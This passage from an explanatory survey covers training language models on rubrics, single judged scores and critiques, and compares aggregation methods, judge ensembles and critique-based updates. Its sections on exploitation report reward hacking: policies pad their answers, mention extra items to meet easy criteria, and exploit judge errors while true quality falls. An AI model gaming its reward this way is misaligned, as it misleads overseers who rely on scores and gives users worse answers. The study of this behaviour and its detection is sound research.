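| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

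The people who wrote the summaries decided which of the reported flaws were valid. The valid share hardly changed, but labelers reported more flaws, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Labelers took most of the flaws they reported from the AI and edited only 15% of those.

The critiques also lowered the average overall rating of AI-written summaries, from 5.6 to 4.9. Some of that drop was probably deserved, since unassisted labelers had missed real flaws, though some may have come from critiques that were plausible but wrong. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with an independent measure of quality, so the experiment shows that AI critiques help people find flaws, but not that they make people's overall scores more accurate.

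People can accept wrong suggestions, as they did with some of the fake errors in Riley and colleagues' translation study. A fluent but wrong critique could be harder to dismiss than a highlighted word because it includes an argument for the mistake, or easier because the reader can check that argument.

An experiment could test when AI critiques help evaluators and when they mislead them by including both planted flaws and false critiques. Evaluators would give an answer an overall score, read a randomly assigned critique that is either sound or misleading, then score the answer again. If the critiques work as intended, the second score should fall when the flaw is real and stay the same when it isn't. The first score would record what the evaluator thought before reading the AI's reasons.

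## Training AI models on rubrics, single scores or critiques

A model trained on a score learns, over hundreds of rounds, to write whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. Two scoring methods that rank existing answers almost identically can therefore produce very different models.

### From a rubric to an update

Reinforcement learning from a rubric usually starts with a question and a rubric for that question. The *policy*, which is the model in training, writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. An LLM judge marks each answer against the rubric, and the result becomes a single number, the reward. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's *advantage*:

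advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. This method is usually called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question, so the policy learns nothing from a question if all its answers get the same reward.

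Gunjal and colleagues distinguish two ways of turning a rubric into a single reward score. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and a formula computes the weighted share of criteria met. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" in place of numerical weights, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

The small warfarin rubric shows how they can differ. Answer A meets only the essential criterion, the warning against ibuprofen, and answer B meets the other three. A third answer, C, meets only the criterion of being easy to follow. Suppose a judge that reads the whole rubric treats the ibuprofen error as disqualifying and gives A a 6, B a 2 and C a 1.

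| | Weighted share | Advantage | Judge's rating | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.43 | +0.3 | 6 | +1.4 |
| Answer B | 0.57 | +1.0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Answer C | 0.13 | −1.4 | 1 | −0.9 |

Explicit aggregation makes B more likely despite its dangerous advice, while implicit aggregation makes it less likely. The formula would also have put A ahead of B if the weight on the warning had been above 1.3, the total for the other three criteria, but somebody would have had to choose that weight in advance.

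### What *Rubrics as Rewards* compared

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. The researchers assigned weights to essential, important and optional criteria, and a weight of 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall, such as misinformation.

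They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors. Implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's plain 1–10 rating without a rubric. In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
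|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating, with an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Judge's rating, with an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

All the rewards in this table are judged scores, so the table shows the value of giving a judge explicit criteria, not of adding them up. The fairest comparison is between 23.9% and 32.0%, because neither method used a reference answer. The gain doesn't seem to depend on a strong model writing the rubric, since rubrics written by the small Qwen-7B-Instruct led to 31.9% in a similar test. But HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which probably favours policies trained on rubrics.

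There is much less evidence on explicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues report that implicit aggregation had the strongest results overall, but they show its lead only in a chart, without giving a number, and they left explicit aggregation out of the further experiment. The two methods also differed in more than how they weighed the criteria. For explicit aggregation, the judge checked each criterion separately and the researchers picked the weights by hand, whereas for implicit aggregation the judge formed one overall impression. Any lead could come from better weighing, from differences in how accurately the judge applied the criteria, or from an unlucky choice of weights. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing.

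One result suggests that telling the judge which criteria were essential made little difference. Policies scored 37.2% when the judge had this information and 38.8% when it didn't. Two experiments that appear to use the same set-up produced scores of 35.9% and 37.2%, so a gap of this size may be noise.

### Changing only the aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes much closer to a fair test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the same criteria and training method, changing only how they turned the criteria into a reward. A different AI judge then scored the resulting models on *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness uses criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

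| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One judged score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the judged score gave better results on both measures than training on the weighted sum. Appropriateness was 10.7 points higher, while the variation between training runs was only about two points. But training on the weighted sum had lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, and using the judged score instead recovered only 38% of that loss. The untrained model was still the most appropriate, partly because it gave cautious answers that met few of the specific criteria.

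The weighted sum failed because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and checked how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore gain more by mentioning extra items than it loses by omitting the main advice. After training, answers were four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. A version trained to write answers 42% shorter was hardly more appropriate (27.1), so length wasn't the main problem.

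Giving reward only when a response meets every criterion in a group changes this incentive. If a group has three criteria and the policy meets them independently, improving on one raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance of meeting the other two. That chance is 81% if the policy meets each of them 90% of the time, but 4% if it meets each 20% of the time, so in the second case an isolated mention adds almost no reward.

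Grouping the original criteria did nearly as well as using a single judged score. Most of the judged score's advantage could therefore come from not letting easy criteria make up for hard ones, which a developer can also achieve with a scoring rule. The result is good evidence against simply adding up the criteria scores in medicine, but it does little to show that the judged score reflected anything the criteria left out.

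The pattern was similar for general dialogue. In science, where criteria require real derivations, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points, and neither the judged score nor grouping the original criteria recovered more than 3.2 points. In creative writing, the weighted sum instead raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why. The medical policy with the highest appropriateness, 66.3, learned by imitating example answers, without a reward, though it also got worse at multiple-choice medical questions.

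### Weights and scales

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, conclude that sophisticated ways of combining criterion scores add little once the criteria are fixed. They tested four methods on 1,500 cases with criteria written by experts. Across the methods, accuracy in picking the better of two answers ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one AI judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

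This doesn't contradict the medical results. All four methods were sums, so strength on one criterion could make up for weakness on another. Qian and colleagues also ranked existing answers, which no policy had optimised for those sums. Their finding is about which weights to use, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a consistent result, with a reweighted sum reaching an appropriateness of 25.3, no better than the original. Equal weights had also worked well in the hiring formulas.

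Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that improving a rubric's criteria raised accuracy more than improving their weights. On a test of difficult pairs, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and only 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the question alone. The researchers then split broad criteria into narrower ones and removed those that overlapped or favoured a weaker model's answers. With equal weights, these rubrics raised accuracy to 70.0%. Accuracy was 72.4% with weights chosen by a language model and 73.3% with weights that corrected for correlations between criteria, so that a quality covered by two criteria was not counted twice.

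Giving criteria equal weights may not give them equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges whose score for a criterion reflects their confidence that the answer meets it. They define a criterion's *reward gain* as its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. If two equally weighted criteria have gains of 30 and 10, meeting the first adds three times as much to the reward as meeting the second.

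Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because rescaling also magnifies noise. If two criteria have gains of 25 and 5, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 5, dividing each score by its gain leaves noise of 0.2 in the first and 1.0 in the second. The criterion that the judge scores less reliably then adds more noise. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers. This produced the best rankings of the methods they compared, and the best score on a writing benchmark when they used it in training.

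Converting the judge's confidence to a yes or no hurt the ranking far more, cutting the share of perfectly ordered groups from 75.3% to 31.4%, partly because it created many ties. Some of the information missing from a weighted sum is therefore lost before the judgments are added up.

Scores can also bunch together. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give the example of copying text from an image, where an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. Their method stretches the scores within each group of answers. If the pass mark is 0.5 and three answers score 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the new scores are 0.50, 0.81 and 1.00. A gate then sets the reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. On 15 tests of image understanding, the method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than training on the final answer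 alone. The experiment changed the criteria, the checking and the way scores were combined all at once, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. When applied to rubric criteria, the method beat ordinary rubric training by 1.7 points on average, and typical answers were 11% to 48% shorter.

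### Several judges

With implicit aggregation, the choice of judge matters as much as the choice of weights does in a formula. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same rubrics with five different judges. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after, depending on the judge.

Averaging two judges' ratings gave 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. Liu and colleagues then tried giving more weight to the more confident judge. They calculated the variance of each judge's rating from the probabilities it assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5, and set its weight to 1/(1 + variance). For example, suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, so its weight is 1, and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, which gives a mean of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2.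 The combined rating is then 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

Confidence weighting alone scored 0.330, slightly below the best single judge. The score rose to 0.364 when the researchers also ignored answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed. GPT-4o-mini was one of the two judges in that ensemble and also scored the test, which may have helped the ensemble's score. On a set of difficult science questions, the best ensemble scored only slightly higher than the best single judge (0.412 versus 0.406).

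### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having three stronger AI judges check the judge used in training. All the rewards in the study were weighted sums.

During training on medical questions, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected some of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share they rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that addressed the right topic without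 making the required point.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as did *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the medical run, HealthBench scores peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer who watched only the training reward would not have known when to stop.

A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After a policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics made this likely, because about 90% of their weight rewarded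 answers for containing something and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent.

In this case, the judges' overall score added information to the rubric score, at least about how the judges saw the answers. AI judges often favour long answers, but that bias can't explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones. However, Mahmoud and colleagues had also asked them to rate conciseness, which may have made them stricter about length.

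Overall verdicts without a rubric can also conflict sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared a model's answers from before and after training on a weighted sum. Both judges usually preferred the earlier answers in medicine, but in science GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the harm to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the scores. Both explanations can be right, since changing only how the scores were combined recovered some of the loss but far from all of it.

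*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a rubric can miss. A user asks for an analysis of the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from one general point of view rewards listing all the companies and describing each, so an answer can score well by giving a few facts about one company after another. Rubrics written from several points of view, including a user's and an expert's, also reward admitting that the task is impractical and proposing a narrower one. Models trained on such rubrics scored 1.7 and 3.4 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the best single-viewpoint rubrics.

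### How policies exploit judged scores

Policies trained on a single judged score can learn to pad their answers too. In Liu and colleagues' test, 4% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit before training, and 97% did after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The HealthBench score under that limit fell from 0.266 to 0.208. The share of answers reaching the limit was 76% with DeepSeek's model as the judge and 16% with Google's. For GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty more than halved the average answer's length and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

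The weighted sum rewards a model for meeting any criterion that is easy to meet, whoever the judge is, while a judge's overall score rewards whatever impresses that particular judge. Computing the sum also leaves a record of the result on each criterion, which let Mahmoud and colleagues trace their policies' gains to particular kinds of criteria. Ratings from 1 to 10 alone wouldn't have shown why the ratings rose.

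Their paper also describes a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. It measures how likely the policy would be, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it gives when the rubric is in its instructions. Within each training run, this measure correlated with the stronger judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores did.

Other researchers change the rubric during training, to give the policy less time to exploit any one version. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights them in response to the policy's errors. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a specialist model for open-ended health questions that first imitated example answers, then trained on a judge's overall ratings, and then on weighted sums from new rubrics. A language model wrote these rubrics after seeing the specialist's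 current answers beside four reference answers. The finished KMed-31B model learned from this specialist and several others as teachers, rather than training on these rewards directly.

### Critiques as a training signal

A single reward doesn't identify which part of an answer was at fault. GRPO applies the same advantage to every word in an answer, so a low reward for answer B makes its clear layout less likely along with its advice on ibuprofen. The policy learns to separate the two only from many other answers. A critique such as "wrong about ibuprofen" identifies the fault immediately, but developers need a way to use it to update the model.

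One way to train a model on critiques is to have it revise its answers. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model write an answer, read a critique of it and write a second answer. They then train the model to produce the second answer from the original question alone, because users won't supply a critique. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange mostly improved the model's revisions and did little for its first answers.

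The method still needs a score, to show whether the revision was an improvement:

advantage of a revision = its reward − mean reward of the first answers

When critiques work well, comparing revisions with one another, as GRPO would, wastes most of them. If each revision has a 99% chance of being right, 92% of groups of eight provide no training signal because all their revisions are right. If revisions are instead compared with the average first answer, and 30% of first answers were right, every correct revision has an advantage of 0.7.

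Another difficulty is that the policy wrote the revision with the critique's help. In theory, the program should weight each revision by the probability that the policy would write it without the critique, divided by the probability with it. This ratio is multiplied across every word, so if each of 500 words is just 2% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004, while another revision's weight might be thousands of times larger. Song and colleagues found that dropping this correction made training more stable and improved the final results, although it introduces some bias.

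They also tried training the policy to predict the critique. The policy then learns from failed answers too, and can later criticise its own drafts. Both methods did better than ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) turns feedback into a training signal for each word. A copy of the policy is given the feedback and acts as the teacher, and the policy learns to match the teacher's predictions for each next word. In the warfarin case, the teacher's predictions would differ from the policy's most around ibuprofen and hardly at all in the section on heat pads, so the update would concentrate on the error. In scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming, this method needed fewer attempts and reached higher final accuracy than strong methods that used only a score.

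However, it also beat those methods when the only feedback was a score. In that case, it showed the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem. So some of the benefit comes from the word-by-word teaching and doesn't require a critique.

Developers can also use critiques without retraining the model. In prompt editing, a second model reads a batch of critiques and rewrites the instructions the first model follows. The developer keeps the new instructions if they lead to better scores on other questions. People can read and correct the instructions, but instructions can't teach a model a skill it lacks.

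People's comments can serve the same purpose as AI critiques. The earlier experiment, for example, trained a model on rewrites of the passages annotators had disliked.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer, so the score is reliable even when the critique is wrong. With Song and colleagues' formula, if a bad critique turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the revision gets a negative advantage, and training makes the policy less likely to produce it. In medicine or essay writing, the score would have to come from a judge, perhaps the same one that wrote the critique.

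Written feedback also has to address the specific answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a version of self-distillation in which the teacher model is given the rubric instead of a critique. This lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 36.6, while training on the weighted sum of the same criteria raised it to 45.6. The self-distillation run generated less text for training, which may explain part of the gap. But a rubric lists what any good answer needs, so the teacher still had to identify what was wrong with each answer.
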